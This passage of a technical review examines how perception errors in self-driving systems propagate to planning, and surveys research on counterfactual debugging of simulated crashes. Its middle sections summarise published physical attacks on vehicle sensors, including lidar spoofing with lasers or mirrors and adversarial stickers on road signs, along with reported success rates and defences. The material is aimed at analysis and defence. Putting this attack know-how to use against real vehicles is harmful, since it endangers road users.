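PKL measures any change in the plan, so even an error that happens to improve the plan counts against the detector. It is also calculated as if, during the few seconds it covers, other road users won't react and the car will receive no new information, so it misses the closed-loop effects by which a wrong swerve can lead to another wrong detection.

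### Passing on doubt, and perfect predictions that don't help

To test whether passing on uncertainty about labels improves driving, Shah and colleagues used two nearly identical prediction networks. HAICU can take in each object's class probabilities, position and motion, while Trajectron++ receives only the position and motion. Both sent their predictions to the same planner, which keeps the car out of areas where another road user is likely to be.

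They tested the pairs in closed loop on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, whose overall score covers progress, comfort and safety. When the system planned eight seconds ahead, HAICU scored 0.79 and Trajectron++ 0.55. At three seconds, the scores were 0.72 and 0.64. A simple method that assumes everyone keeps their current speed scored 0.72 at eight seconds and 0.70 at three. Given the margins of error, HAICU clearly beat Trajectron++ over eight seconds, but its lead over the simple method could be due to chance.

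HAICU had learned from data that included class probabilities, but nuPlan doesn't supply them, so in the closed-loop test HAICU had no real uncertainty about labels to pass on. The experiment therefore shows that the network trained with class uncertainty led to better driving, but it doesn't directly show that sending the planner such uncertainty during a drive would help.

Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to how HAICU spreads its probabilities. Over eight seconds, HAICU's predicted positions were less accurate than those of Trajectron++, with an average error of 5.7 metres compared with 4.7 metres for the best of five guesses. But HAICU gave higher probability to the paths that road users took, and the planner uses the whole spread of possible positions.

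They also shrank or widened that spread before it reached the planner. Cutting HAICU's variances to a third raised the closed-loop score from 0.73 to 0.77. The car made more progress but had less time to a possible collision. With Trajectron++, the score followed no clear pattern and never rose above 0.58. HAICU's gain is small, given that the same set-up scored 0.79 unaltered in the main comparison.

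In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested how much integrated planners, which work out other road users' movements and the car's own path together, gain from better predictions. They ran each planner with its own predictions, with the true future movements of nearby road users, and with the predictions blanked out. The table gives scores out of 100 for 1,118 fairly ordinary scenarios in which simulated vehicles reacted to the car.

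| Planner | Own predictions | True future movements | No predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.23 | 64.04 | 54.81 |
| GameFormer | 34.98 | 34.82 | 26.71 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 80.95 | 81.15 | 51.14 |
| DIPP | 77.65 | 79.02 | 56.86 |

Blanking out the predictions worsened every planner's performance, so the planners use them. But perfect predictions hardly helped, and they made one planner, DTPP, worse. On a harder set of 80 scenarios, all four planners scored lower with perfect predictions than with their own. In one example, DTPP hit a crossing pedestrian when given the pedestrian's true future path, but avoided the collision when using its own inaccurate prediction.

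One possible reason is that a planner trained alongside a particular predictor adapts to that predictor's usual errors, so correct predictions become unfamiliar input. The Waymo school bus fault may have arisen in a similar way. Distelzweig and colleagues don't settle on an explanation for each planner, but they argue that a common limit is the set of paths a planner considers. For example, a planner that never considers changing lanes can't use an accurate forecast of a gap in the next lane.

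In one experiment, a simple rule-based planner that follows its current lane was given extra paths along other lanes. Its score on the harder scenarios rose from 41.88 to 63.66. Giving it four times as many paths of the original kind raised the score only to 42.96.

These results conflict less with those of Shah and colleagues than they first appear to. In both studies, the accuracy of predicted positions was a poor indicator of driving quality. Shah and colleagues' planner responds to the spread of possible positions, which the tests with perfect predictions didn't examine. Distelzweig and colleagues also kept the current object list correct, so their study doesn't measure how these planners handle a missed or mislabelled object. It does suggest that some prediction errors would do little harm, because the planner would have made little use of a correct prediction.

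### When errors spread and when they are absorbed

Small, bounded errors are the easiest to absorb, provided the planner or controller leaves enough room for them. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) calculated whether a controller could keep a simple electric motor's speed and current between −0.5 and 0.5 despite such errors. At each step, they worked out every state the motor could reach, given the largest possible error in the estimate of its present state. When speed and current were both estimated at 0.45 at the start, one controller was guaranteed to keep the motor within the limits if the error was at most 0.05. They could not guarantee this for errors of 0.1 or more.

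The choice of controller matters too, because a controller that responds strongly to its input also responds strongly to errors in that input. Wang and colleagues tried four stable controllers, meaning that each eventually brought the motor back to rest. With the same 0.05 error, they could verify only three as safe. The fourth may also have been safe, because the method overestimates the range of possible states. The approach suits errors in position or speed, but it doesn't easily extend to a missed pedestrian, because there is no measured position whose error could be limited.

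Random errors can be large without affecting safety. When Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, they added random errors to the measured distance, with a standard deviation of up to 12%, or 2.4 metres for someone 20 metres away. The car stayed about as safe as with perfect perception, although it drove less consistently. Errors that change direction from frame to frame partly cancel out. In Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment, much smaller errors, averaging a few centimetres, contributed to collisions because a search had chosen their timing and direction.

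A change of scene can also reverse which errors are dangerous. In another version of the crossing, Piazzoni and colleagues let the system detect the pedestrian perfectly in every frame but sometimes lose the track and treat the pedestrian as a new object. As the probability of losing the track approached one half, the system could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it neither predicted the crossing nor braked. This reproduces the central failure in Tempe without any error in the pedestrian's label or position.

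When the car was following another vehicle, however, frequent short losses were easier to handle than rare long ones. The vehicle ahead was already in the car's path, so even an isolated detection gave the planner a reason to brake. A pedestrian at the side of the road is a hazard only if they are heading into the car's path, and the system needs several linked detections to work out their direction. Engineers who set their tolerance for lost tracks using only car-following tests would therefore make it too lenient for people crossing the road.

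## Sensor attacks followed from the sensor to the vehicle's motion

Sadeghi and colleagues inserted perception errors directly into the planner's list of objects. A roadside attacker, by contrast, has to introduce a false object through a lidar, a camera or a satellite receiver, and it can affect the brakes only if no stage in between filters it out.

Zhang and colleagues tried to work out which sensor attacks could affect a vehicle's motion. Their September 2025 survey, since revised, covers 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. It is also useful for studying ordinary errors because, as in the simulator experiments, the researchers know where each error began.

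### Which errors can cause which

The survey's main tool is a graph that starts with physical attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign or a laser aimed at a lidar. Links called edges connect these attacks to errors inside the system, and those errors to physical outcomes such as braking or a collision.

Each error is rated low, medium or high for how precisely the attacker controls it, how steadily it lasts from frame to frame, and how large it is. It is also rated by its distance from the car. An edge can require particular ratings. For example, a tracking error needs a detection error that lasts more than one frame.

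An edge exists only if the later stage uses what the earlier stage got wrong. A localisation error therefore requires an upstream error that affects the car's estimate of its own position or motion, such as a false satellite position. Mistaking a bicycle for a pedestrian doesn't affect that estimate. A planning error requires a change in something the planner uses, such as whether an obstacle exists, what colour a traffic light is or where the car is.

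Some links between the sensor and the vehicle's motion hold only in certain scenes. A late detection may cause a crash or make no difference, depending on how fast the vehicles are closing on each other. The scene can also affect whether the detector fails at all. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a printed patch clearly worsened object detection in a scene called "Opposing Passing" but had little effect in right turns, and a camouflage pattern did the reverse.

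Other edges require two errors at once. If the system combines camera and lidar detections, a pedestrian may disappear from the combined list only if both sensors miss them. If a map check or filtering over time would probably correct an error, the graph either omits the edge or marks it "only if recovery fails". A planning error counts as affecting the vehicle's motion only if it changes the commanded movement and no safety override cancels it.

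Whether an error passes from one stage to the next can depend on the software. In one physical experiment, objects placed around a parked car distorted its detected position, and prediction errors then led to needless hard braking. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo wouldn't predict a path for a stationary car, so the error would stop there.

### Two routes for a ghost car

Suppose a laser makes the lidar report a car that isn't there. The most direct effect would be for the planner to respond by braking hard, but it would do so only if the fake car appeared close to the vehicle. A nearby car should return a dense cloud of points, which is difficult to fake. Zhang and colleagues judge a fake car closer than about five metres hard to produce against a modern lidar with a well-configured detector. A distant one is easier to produce but gives the planner no reason to brake hard, so the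 attack is unlikely to cause hard braking in this way.

The longer route begins with a moving ghost that is further away. Tracking raises the error's steadiness from medium to high. Prediction then extends the track into the car's path, changing the error's distance from medium to close, which the laser could not do alone. The planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

This second route is inferred from known steps. It also works only if the false lidar detection survives being combined with camera data and the attacker can keep up the deception. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found it much harder to sustain a prediction error for six frames than to cause one in a single frame.

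### What the survey covered and how its authors checked it

The survey's main table lists 34 kinds of attack and how each leads to a physical outcome, though the count elsewhere in the text is 38. Zhang and colleagues add 12 that they think researchers have overlooked, and tested three of these on recorded scenes from nuScenes.

In the first trial, the attack switched the label of a nearby car between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second the tracker had discarded the original track, and the replacement was too new for the prediction network to use, so the car had no predicted path. Uber's software lost a pedestrian's history in much the same way in Tempe, though no one was attacking it.

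The second trial delayed the lidar data by one second, and the detector, which combines lidar with camera images, missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. In the third, an error of less than a metre in the car's estimate of its own position caused the prediction network to forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. The prediction can be wrong here even when perception and tracking work correctly, because the system uses its own position to place other road users on the map.

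All three trials used recordings and stopped at perception or prediction. They support the middle edges of the graph but don't show that a car would have braked or crashed.

Two experts built each graph, and 15 outside specialists in vehicle security each reviewed one for a paper they had written or knew well. On each of six aspects of correctness, at least 90% of the reviewers rated the graph correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how it represented uncertainty. The review is a good check against misreading the papers, but a graph that matches its paper can still repeat overly optimistic claims about what would happen on a road.

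For the survey, language models also drew graphs from the same papers. About 65 to 70% of these graphs had no structural errors. But the models seldom caught mistakes in the graphs drawn by people, and several added a sensor-fusion step that the paper didn't contain.

The low score for uncertainty reflects a real limit of the graph, which shows where a route could break but has no probabilities to show how often it would. If each edge in a five-edge route held 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole route would work only 17% of the time, even though it looks complete in the graph.

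### Fooling a detector without moving the car

Researchers have often scored attacks by the detector's failure rate, which can be misleading, as perception scores were in the planner experiments. If a detector misses a stop sign at 60 metres but finds it at 30, a car travelling at 10 m/s can still stop in time, because gentle braking at 3 m/s² would stop it in about 17 metres.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) was the first study to measure whether attacks that hide objects from detectors also change how the vehicle drives. It tested three such attacks with tracking, planning and control included. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite the 2023 study's finding that an attack could make the detector miss more than 70% of the time and still not affect the driving. According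 to *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), this was largely because the attacks' designers had ignored physical details such as acceleration limits, steering rates and where the sensors sit on the car.

The best figures for production cars come from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025. They tested four recent car models with stickers designed to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

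One likely reason is that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it. After detecting a sign for one second, they still had it in memory a minute later. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car might detect it. If there are ten such chances and the attack works 90% of the time at each, independently, it hides the sign in only 35% of approaches. Memory makes attacks that use a false sign easier, because the car has to detect the sign only once. With a 10% chance of detection at each of the ten chances, a false sign would succeed in 65% of approaches.

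Memory can't be the whole explanation. Both successful stickers hid the stop sign in all three runs from a car that has sign memory, and no sticker worked on the one car without it. Wang and colleagues designed the stickers using publicly available detectors, so most may have failed because they didn't transfer to the cars' own software. The tests were run at 5 mph and measured whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, so they don't show how a self-driving car would have moved.

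Sensor attacks sometimes change the vehicle's motion. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirror reflections to create a false obstacle for a real car running Autoware at 8 km/h. The detector labelled it a vehicle with up to 74% confidence, and the car stopped. In some runs the false obstacle appeared only a few metres away, the short route that Zhang and colleagues thought impractical with a laser. A dead end in the graph may therefore block only one means of attack. The paper proposes checking lidar against cameras as a defence.

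Zhang and colleagues' graph also leaves out end-to-end driving networks, but *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that an image patch raised one such planner's collision rate from 8.3% to 25% on a recorded drive.

Zhang and colleagues sort defences by the edges they block. A lidar that varies the timing of its pulses makes false returns harder to insert, while consistency checks can reject an object that moves implausibly. Combining sensors blocks many intermediate routes, although some attacks on one sensor still bias the combined result. Researchers had tested only 4 of 59 detection and localisation attacks against systems that combined sensors, so the published success rates for the other 55 are weak evidence of how well those attacks would work on cars that combine sensors.

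### Attack or ordinary error?

Yahia and colleagues write that Autoware "performed exactly as it was designed to" when it stopped for the reflection. The car's log would show a vehicle detected ahead and a sensible stop. Glass windows, wet roads and glossy bodywork can also reflect lidar pulses like a mirror, so an accidental reflection could leave the same record. The object list has no field for whether someone placed a mirror there on purpose.

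Investigators would first have to rule out many causes other than an attack. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues faults in cameras, radar and lidar that can distort or eliminate perception. It notes that public datasets of poor conditions mostly cover weather and contain few examples of hardware, calibration or firmware faults. With so few examples, it is hard to say that a strange recording looks unlike any ordinary fault.

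Nguyen and colleagues looked for signatures of different attacks on small test cars. Flooding the system with delays lowered the frame rate but barely changed the steering. An attack that repeatedly recalculated its changes to the image altered the steering and increased the computer's load. False lane markings projected onto the floor changed the steering while load and frame rate stayed normal.

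These signatures are less useful for telling an attack from an accident. The extra load arose because the attack ran on the car's own computer, and a sticker made beforehand would add none. An overloaded system drops frames even when no one is attacking it, as Apollo did when it received too much lidar data. The projected markings left the signature one would expect from any misleading paint on the road.

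A second sensor can show that something was physically wrong with the first one's data. In Yahia and colleagues' tests, a thermal camera showed only background temperature where the lidar reported a vehicle. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) detected false lidar data by comparing the position the data implied with dead reckoning, an estimate of the car's movement from its inertial sensors, which a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't affect. Such a disagreement identifies the data that were wrong but doesn't show whether anyone caused the error deliberately, because it could also come from a lidar fault or, in a long featureless tunnel, from having too few landmarks to match.

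Engineers in other fields also have trouble telling faults from attacks. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that physical measurements alone don't separate the two accurately in small-scale energy systems, and combine them with software records. In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) place one detector beside the controller and another beside the machine it controls. They prove mathematically that faults and tampering produce different patterns of mismatch between expected and measured values at the two points, and test this in simulation.

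Both methods should help if someone has broken into a car's software or altered its messages. They would do much less against a mirror or a sticker, because the attacker leaves the software and messages unaltered. The evidence for that kind of attack is mostly at the roadside, such as a printed pattern on a sign or a mirror with no ordinary reason to be there. Recordings from other cars could show whether the false object appeared only while the mirror or sticker was in place. Investigators would need the raw camera images and lidar points, since an object list contains only the software's interpretation of that data.

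## Finding the faulty component by replacing its output

The researchers who injected perception errors or attacked sensors knew where each failure began because they had caused it. An engineer investigating an unexpected crash in a simulator has to work backwards from the collision and a few thousand messages. One way to do this is to rerun the scene with one component's output replaced by a correct one, called an "ideal substitute". If the crash disappears, the component's real output was part of the cause. The usefulness of this counterfactual test depends heavily on where the correct output comes from.

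### Correcting an image captioner by hand

The idea predates its use in self-driving cars. In 2011 the computer-vision researchers Parikh and Zitnick replaced parts of a vision system with people to find its weakest component. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) extended this method to a photo-captioning system to work out which improvements would help most.

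The captioner ran three components in sequence. A detector listed words for what was in the photograph. A language model, which never received the photograph, turned those words into 500 likely sentences. A reranker then compared the sentences with the photograph and picked one.

Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct each component's output for 1,000 photographs, because nobody had a perfect detector or reranker to swap in. They fed the corrections back into the system, ran the remaining components, and asked workers to judge the new captions.

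| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The reranker mattered more than the detector, although the system's designers had expected a better detector to help most. Part of the reason is that the reranker comes last, so a worker who picks the best of ten captions can reject mistakes made by the detector and the language model as well as the reranker's own.

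Correcting one component sometimes made the whole system perform worse. When workers corrected only the detector's list of activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Removing the computer from the list made the caption worse, because the language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a sentence about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues explain that engineers may have tuned a later component to suppress an earlier one's usual mistakes, so a correct input causes a new failure. The planners that drove worse when researchers gave them perfect predictions may be another example.

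Components can also be "entangled", so that correcting either one alone does little but correcting both helps a lot. The averages barely show this, since the three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points and correcting all three together gained 29.1. But photographs that need two corrections at once may be offset in the average by others for which either of two corrections is enough.

### Ideal outputs from a simulator

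Unlike captioning a photograph, steering a car changes what the system senses next, so the corrected output must be supplied while the scene is running. Human workers can't correct ten object lists a second, so Wan and colleagues take the corrections from the simulator. In their method, called driving violation cause analysis (DVCA), a violation can be a crash, a broken traffic rule or a failure to reach the destination.

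Engineers often debug by deleting things. They can remove a parked van from a simulated street, run the scene again and learn whether the van mattered. They can't do the same with a message, because the next component needs it as input. If the object list simply vanished, prediction would have nothing to work on, and the car might drive differently for that reason alone. So Wan and colleagues replace the message with what the component should have produced:

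- Perception: the simulator's own record of each object's type, size, position and speed.
- Localisation: the car's true position and motion in the simulator.
- Prediction: the path each object will take, which the scenario fixes in advance.
- Control: no steering or braking commands at all, because the simulator moves the car exactly along the planned trajectory.

Planning has no ideal substitute. Wan and colleagues know of no algorithm that guarantees the best plan in the time available, and they add that anyone who had one would have no need to test a planner. The search works around this gap:

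1. Replace everything except planning and run the scene again. If the violation still happens, blame planning, which failed even with correct inputs and perfect execution.
2. If the violation disappears, replace perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time. Stop at the first one whose replacement prevents the violation.
3. Look for a single message. For planning, check the recorded plans in order and report the first that breaks a driving rule. For any other component, find the last message that could have prevented the violation if the component had been right from then on.

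For components other than planning, step 3 is a binary search. In a two-minute test, perception may produce 1,200 messages. DVCA first replaces the second half of them. If that prevents the violation, it tries replacing only the last quarter, and if not, the last three quarters. Each run halves the range that could contain the message being sought, so about 11 runs are enough. The search assumes that correcting a component for longer never makes the outcome worse, but the teddy bear example gives some reason to doubt this.

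Two runs of the same scene also never match exactly. The car may be a few centimetres further along the road in one run than in the other when it produces its 400th object list. Wan and colleagues therefore group messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration, each rounded to a fixed step, and replace the component's outputs in matching states.

### What the benchmark included

Wan and colleagues tested DVCA on Apollo, using faults whose location they already knew. They searched 9,711 past changes to driving software for words such as "collision", rebuilt six real failures in a simulator, and added two from an earlier study. Seven of these eight bugs were in planning and one was in perception. To cover the other components, they injected about 40 faults, such as a missed object, a wrong speed or a wrong steering command.

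DVCA identified the right component every time and the right message in over 98% of cases. It got the message wrong only once, for one of five injected control faults, when it reported a message less than a second away from the faulty one. It took two to four minutes to trace each real planning bug, because step 1 finds these quickly, and roughly 20 minutes at most for the rest. An experienced researcher on the team often spent half a day or a whole day understanding one recorded drive.

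One planning bug made a car stop for two obstacles that were entirely outside its lane. After DVCA identified a bad plan, Wan and colleagues compared the code that ran when the planner produced it with the code that ran for a good plan. Of about 400,000 lines, 53 ran only for the bad plan, and they included the faulty check on whether the car had room to pass.

The scores are good evidence that DVCA finds the kinds of faults it was tested on, but that range is narrow. For seven of the eight real bugs, the search ends at step 1, before the method replaces any single component, so only the perception bug tested the later steps on a real fault. The perfect score for localisation comes from a single injected fault.

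### From program bugs to a learned detector

Program bugs and injected faults usually recur when the scene is re-run, but an unexplained error in a learned detector may not. The network gives the same output for exactly the same input, but a re-run rarely reproduces the input exactly. A cyclist who scores 0.34 in the crash and 0.36 in the re-run returns to the object list even though no component's output was replaced. Shaw and colleagues point out that many simulators are unintentionally random, and that even the order in which the operating system schedules tasks can affect a drive.

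Suppose a crash recurs in only 60% of re-runs with nothing changed. One safe run after replacing perception's output is then weak evidence that perception was at fault, because 40% of runs would be safe anyway. Five safe runs out of five would be much stronger evidence, since that would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Wan and colleagues suggest repeating runs in this way as a future improvement.

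They also assume that only one component is at fault. They base this on Waymo's record of up to 18,000 miles between disengagements, in which the self-driving system hands over control or a human takes it. If a particular bug appears less than once in 18,000 miles, two independent bugs should occur in the same mile less than once in 324 million miles. This is reasonable for rare, unrelated bugs, but a detector makes small errors constantly, and rain at dusk may impair perception and prediction together. The calculation also applies to an average mile, whereas the engineer is examining one in which something is already known to have gone wrong.

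Perfect perception is a harsh standard because a simulator's list of objects can include a pedestrian hidden behind a van. If replacing the detector's output with that list prevents the crash, then detecting the pedestrian would have been enough, but a better detector might still have missed them.

For a crash on a real road, engineers would first have to rebuild the scene in the simulator, and the simulated sensor data would have to cause the same misrecognition. If the simulated cyclist is easier to recognise and the error doesn't recur, there is no faulty output to replace. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids re-running the scene by working from the recording, the documentation and the source code.

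When the faulty component is a detector, a successful search ends at a frame and a score that was too low, rather than at specific lines of code like the 53 to which the bad plan was traced. Wan and colleagues propose retraining the network on that frame with the correct answer, which may fix the error without explaining it. Even with DVCA available, Shaw and colleagues consider it difficult to connect a system's failure to one component's output at one moment.

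### Choosing the better of two sensors

Zhong, Hu and colleagues used a less demanding substitute in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2022). They studied Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines, or fuses, camera and radar estimates of the vehicle ahead. In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres in front of the car. The radar put the distance at 3.9 metres, but the camera network missed the cyclist. By default, Openpilot generally ignored any vehicle ahead unless the camera's confidence exceeded 50%, so the fused output showed an empty lane and the car accelerated into the cyclist.

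To test whether fusion was to blame, Zhong and colleagues reran each crash, replacing the fusion output with whichever sensor estimate was closest to the simulator's true value. The car never received the true value itself, so the reruns tested whether fusion could have done better with the data it had. This is fairer than comparing fusion with perfect knowledge.

They also dealt with randomness before relying on a single re-run. They made the simulator and Openpilot wait for each other at every step, then repeated 100 crashes and 100 safe drives with nothing changed. All 200 ended the same way as before. (The drawback is that the system they tested had none of the communication delays that a real car has.)

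If choosing the best sensor prevents the crash, Zhong and colleagues conclude that the fusion rule was an actual cause. If the crash still happens, they don't rule out the fusion rule as a cause, because a different one might have prevented it. Their search found more than 150 crashes they could attribute to fusion.

They then tested whether a component that engineers could build, with no access to the ground truth, could also prevent the crashes. They changed one of the fusion rules to track vehicles drifting sideways towards the car's lane, and switched to the changed rule shortly before each crash. This prevented between 50% and 86% of the crashes across four test set-ups.

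A crash can have more than one actual cause. In another crash, the camera network's confidence that a car was blocking the road was 49.9%, just short of the threshold. Either a slightly better network or a slightly better rule would have prevented that crash.

### Crashes in which only one component erred

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, approached the problem from the other direction. Their tool varies the weather and the movements of other vehicles to produce simulated crashes that it can attribute to one chosen component. It measures each component's error separately:

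- Perception: how badly the detected boxes overlap the true ones, with more weight on nearby objects.
- Prediction: how far the predicted path is from the true path, after shifting the true path by perception's position error.
- Planning: whether the planned path runs into any object where prediction expects it to be.
- Control: how far the car's actual position and speed are from the plan one step later.

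The shift in the prediction measure separates a component's own errors from inherited ones. If perception places a cyclist half a metre too far left and prediction extends the path correctly from there, the measure gives prediction an error of zero.

The perception measure is less convincing. It takes the average over objects of

(D − d)/D × overlap

and subtracts that from 1, where D is the perception range and d is the object's distance. Anything above 0.5 counts as an error. Consider a single vehicle at 60% of the range, detected perfectly. Its overlap is 1 and its weight is 0.4, so the measured error is 0.6. As printed, the formula can therefore flag perfect perception of distant traffic. It also takes no account of labels.

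Wang and colleagues accept a crash only if the chosen component exceeds its error threshold in the last half second and no other component does. When they ran two older crash-finding tools on Pylot, another open-source driving system, 47 of the 98 crashes from one tool and 190 of the 265 from the other failed this strict test, typically because several components had erred. This casts some doubt on the assumption of a single faulty component but doesn't refute it, because an error that occurs before a crash may not have contributed to it. When Wang and colleagues added moderate random errors to one component's output in drives that had gone normally, an average of 17% or fewer of those drives failed.

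To check whether the blamed component was at fault, they reran the crashes with its output corrected from its first error in that last half second. This prevented 89.2% of the crashes blamed on perception and 89.3% of those blamed on prediction. For planning and control the figure was 100%, but the "correct" output there was immediate braking, which would also prevent many crashes that began with a missed object. The 100% is therefore little evidence that planning or control was at fault. The captioner's reranker had the same advantage, since correcting a late component can undo earlier mistakes.

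The strict rule makes sense for producing clean test cases for the team that maintains one component. It is less suitable for explaining crashes in general, because it excludes complicated ones and because the decisive error may come well before the last half second. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a single component might have prevented some of the excluded crashes.

### When either correction works, and when only both do

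A failure can depend on errors in two components, so that neither alone is responsible. Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist who will swing out so far that no gap remains. The planner overtakes if the estimated gap is at least one metre, and otherwise waits. Perception places the cyclist too near the kerb, prediction underestimates the swing, and each error adds 0.6 metres to the estimated gap. The estimate is therefore 1.2 metres and the car overtakes, but correcting either error would reduce it to 0.6 metres and the car would wait.

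| | Real prediction | Ideal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Real perception | Expects 1.2 m: crash | Expects 0.6 m: waits |
| Ideal perception | Expects 0.6 m: waits | Expects 0 m: waits |

Correcting either perception or prediction prevents the crash, so each team can truthfully say that the crash would not have happened if the other team's component had been better.

Now suppose that each mistake adds 1.1 metres.

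| | Real prediction | Ideal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Real perception | Expects 2.2 m: crash | Expects 1.1 m: crash |
| Ideal perception | Expects 1.1 m: crash | Expects 0 m: waits |

Here neither correction is enough by itself. An engineer who replaced one component's output at a time would wrongly conclude that neither component is faulty, even though their errors are larger than before.

When two components make errors of different sizes, replacing their outputs one at a time can single out one of them. If perception adds 1.2 metres and prediction adds 0.3, correcting perception prevents the crash but correcting prediction does not. Errors in opposite directions can hide each other. If perception adds 1.3 metres and prediction subtracts 0.5, the planner's estimate is 0.8 metres and it waits. Correcting only the prediction then causes a crash, because the estimate rises to 1.3 metres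 and the planner overtakes.

DVCA tests replacing perception's output before prediction's, so in the first table it would identify perception as the faulty component purely because of that order. If no single replacement prevents a violation, the procedure as Wan and colleagues wrote it returns no component.

The result also depends on how ideal prediction is defined. In the tables, ideal prediction adds the correct movement to whatever position perception supplied, which is how Wang and colleagues measure prediction. Wan and colleagues substitute the true future path, which would also correct the cyclist's position. With that substitute, correcting prediction alone would prevent the crash in the second table. DVCA would then identify prediction as the faulty component, although perception's error was just as large.

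Engineers could avoid these order effects by running every combination and reporting the whole table. Four replaceable components give 16 combinations. Running each combination ten times would take about eight hours at three minutes a run, which is roughly how long a simulation took Wang and colleagues. That is practical for one serious crash but not for thousands of failed tests. An average like the one Nushi and colleagues calculated may be more useful for those tests, because it can show which component is most worth improving without assigning each failure to a single component.

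### Tempe as a thought experiment

Wan and colleagues use the Tempe crash to introduce their what-if questions. We can't fill in the table from Uber's re-run, because it changed many things at once, but we can make a reasonable guess from the NTSB's description of the software.

With ideal prediction and the real, changing labels, the planner would have received Elaine Herzberg's path into the car's lane several seconds ahead and could have braked in time, whatever the label was. With ideal perception and Uber's real prediction rules, a steady "pedestrian" label would have preserved her tracking history. The system could then have predicted her path from her observed speed, even though it had no jaywalking goal to assign her. This probably would have prevented the crash too, though that is less certain. If so, the Tempe crash belongs with the first table, and it is equally correct to blame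 the changing labels or the rule that discarded her history.

DVCA would rule out planning as the faulty component at its first step, because a planner given the right objects and paths would have had plenty of time to stop. But full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would, in the best case, have stopped the car just short of her. A planner without the one-second pause and the limits on braking might therefore have prevented the crash even with the same bad inputs. DVCA can't test this, because it has no ideal planner to substitute.

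MoDitector's rule might well identify planning as the faulty component instead. In the last half second, the system placed Herzberg in the car's lane, and the wrong label "bicycle" would not count as a perception error under that rule. But the car was still heading for her, and the system had planned almost no braking.

Searching for a single message could also mislead developers. The car still had just enough time to stop about 2.1 seconds before impact, so the last perception output that mattered probably came then or slightly earlier. A developer who opened only that frame would find the wrong label, "bicycle", but would miss the label changes that had repeatedly erased the record of the pedestrian's movement.

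## Finding the cause by altering the scene or reading the recording

Replacing a component's output with an ideal substitute only works if someone can supply the correct output, and nobody can do that for planning. Engineers can instead change something else, such as the objects in the street or the software's settings. They can also search the recording for the fault without changing anything, and researchers now use language models to do this.

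There is little research on debugging self-driving systems, which means finding and repairing the fault behind a failure. Researchers have done far more work on testing, which reveals that a system fails. Shaw and colleagues searched for debugging papers from January 2015 to February 2025. They screened the 2,000 most relevant of 6,641 results and kept 15, two of which only catalogued past bugs and their repairs.

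Debugging is hard partly because symptoms often appear long after the fault. By the time a small perception error affects the car's motion, planning and control may be behaving oddly too. An engineer working backwards from the impact examines planning and control first, and their outputs look abnormal whether or not they are at fault. Different faults can also look the same from outside, which is why nobody could diagnose Waymo's closed-lane incidents just by watching the cars.

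### Changing the street, then the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) looks for two causes of each accident. The "triggering entity" is something outside the car, such as a particular truck, and the "misconfiguration" is a software setting whose value made the car respond badly. The Apollo driving software has 1,114 settings, including the gap to leave beside an obstacle.

Their main example comes from LAV, an open-source driving system. In simulation, an LAV car made an emergency stop in the middle of a roundabout for no obvious reason. ROCAS traces such an accident in four steps:

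1. Rebuild the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and the vehicles around it.
2. Leave the software alone and look for the smallest change to the scene that prevents the accident. Here, removing a red truck ahead let the car drive on.
3. Compare the messages from the two runs, with and without the accident, to find the component that diverged first.
4. Restore the original scene and change only that component's settings. Raising LAV's threshold for emergency braking prevented the stop, whereas raising its speed limit didn't.

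A neural network had used the camera images to estimate the probability that the car should brake. With the truck in view, the estimate stayed around 0.2, above the 0.1 threshold at which LAV stopped the car. Feng and colleagues attribute the estimate to features that the truck shared with a red traffic light. That is plausible, but removing the whole truck doesn't show whether its colour, rather than its size or position, raised the estimate.

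Without restrictions, the search could prevent almost any accident by freezing the traffic or the car itself, which would be a useless answer. ROCAS therefore gives priority to small changes to a few properties, and to changes that leave the vehicles' paths before the accident nearly the same. When changing the scene, it also gives priority to objects close to the car and in front of it.

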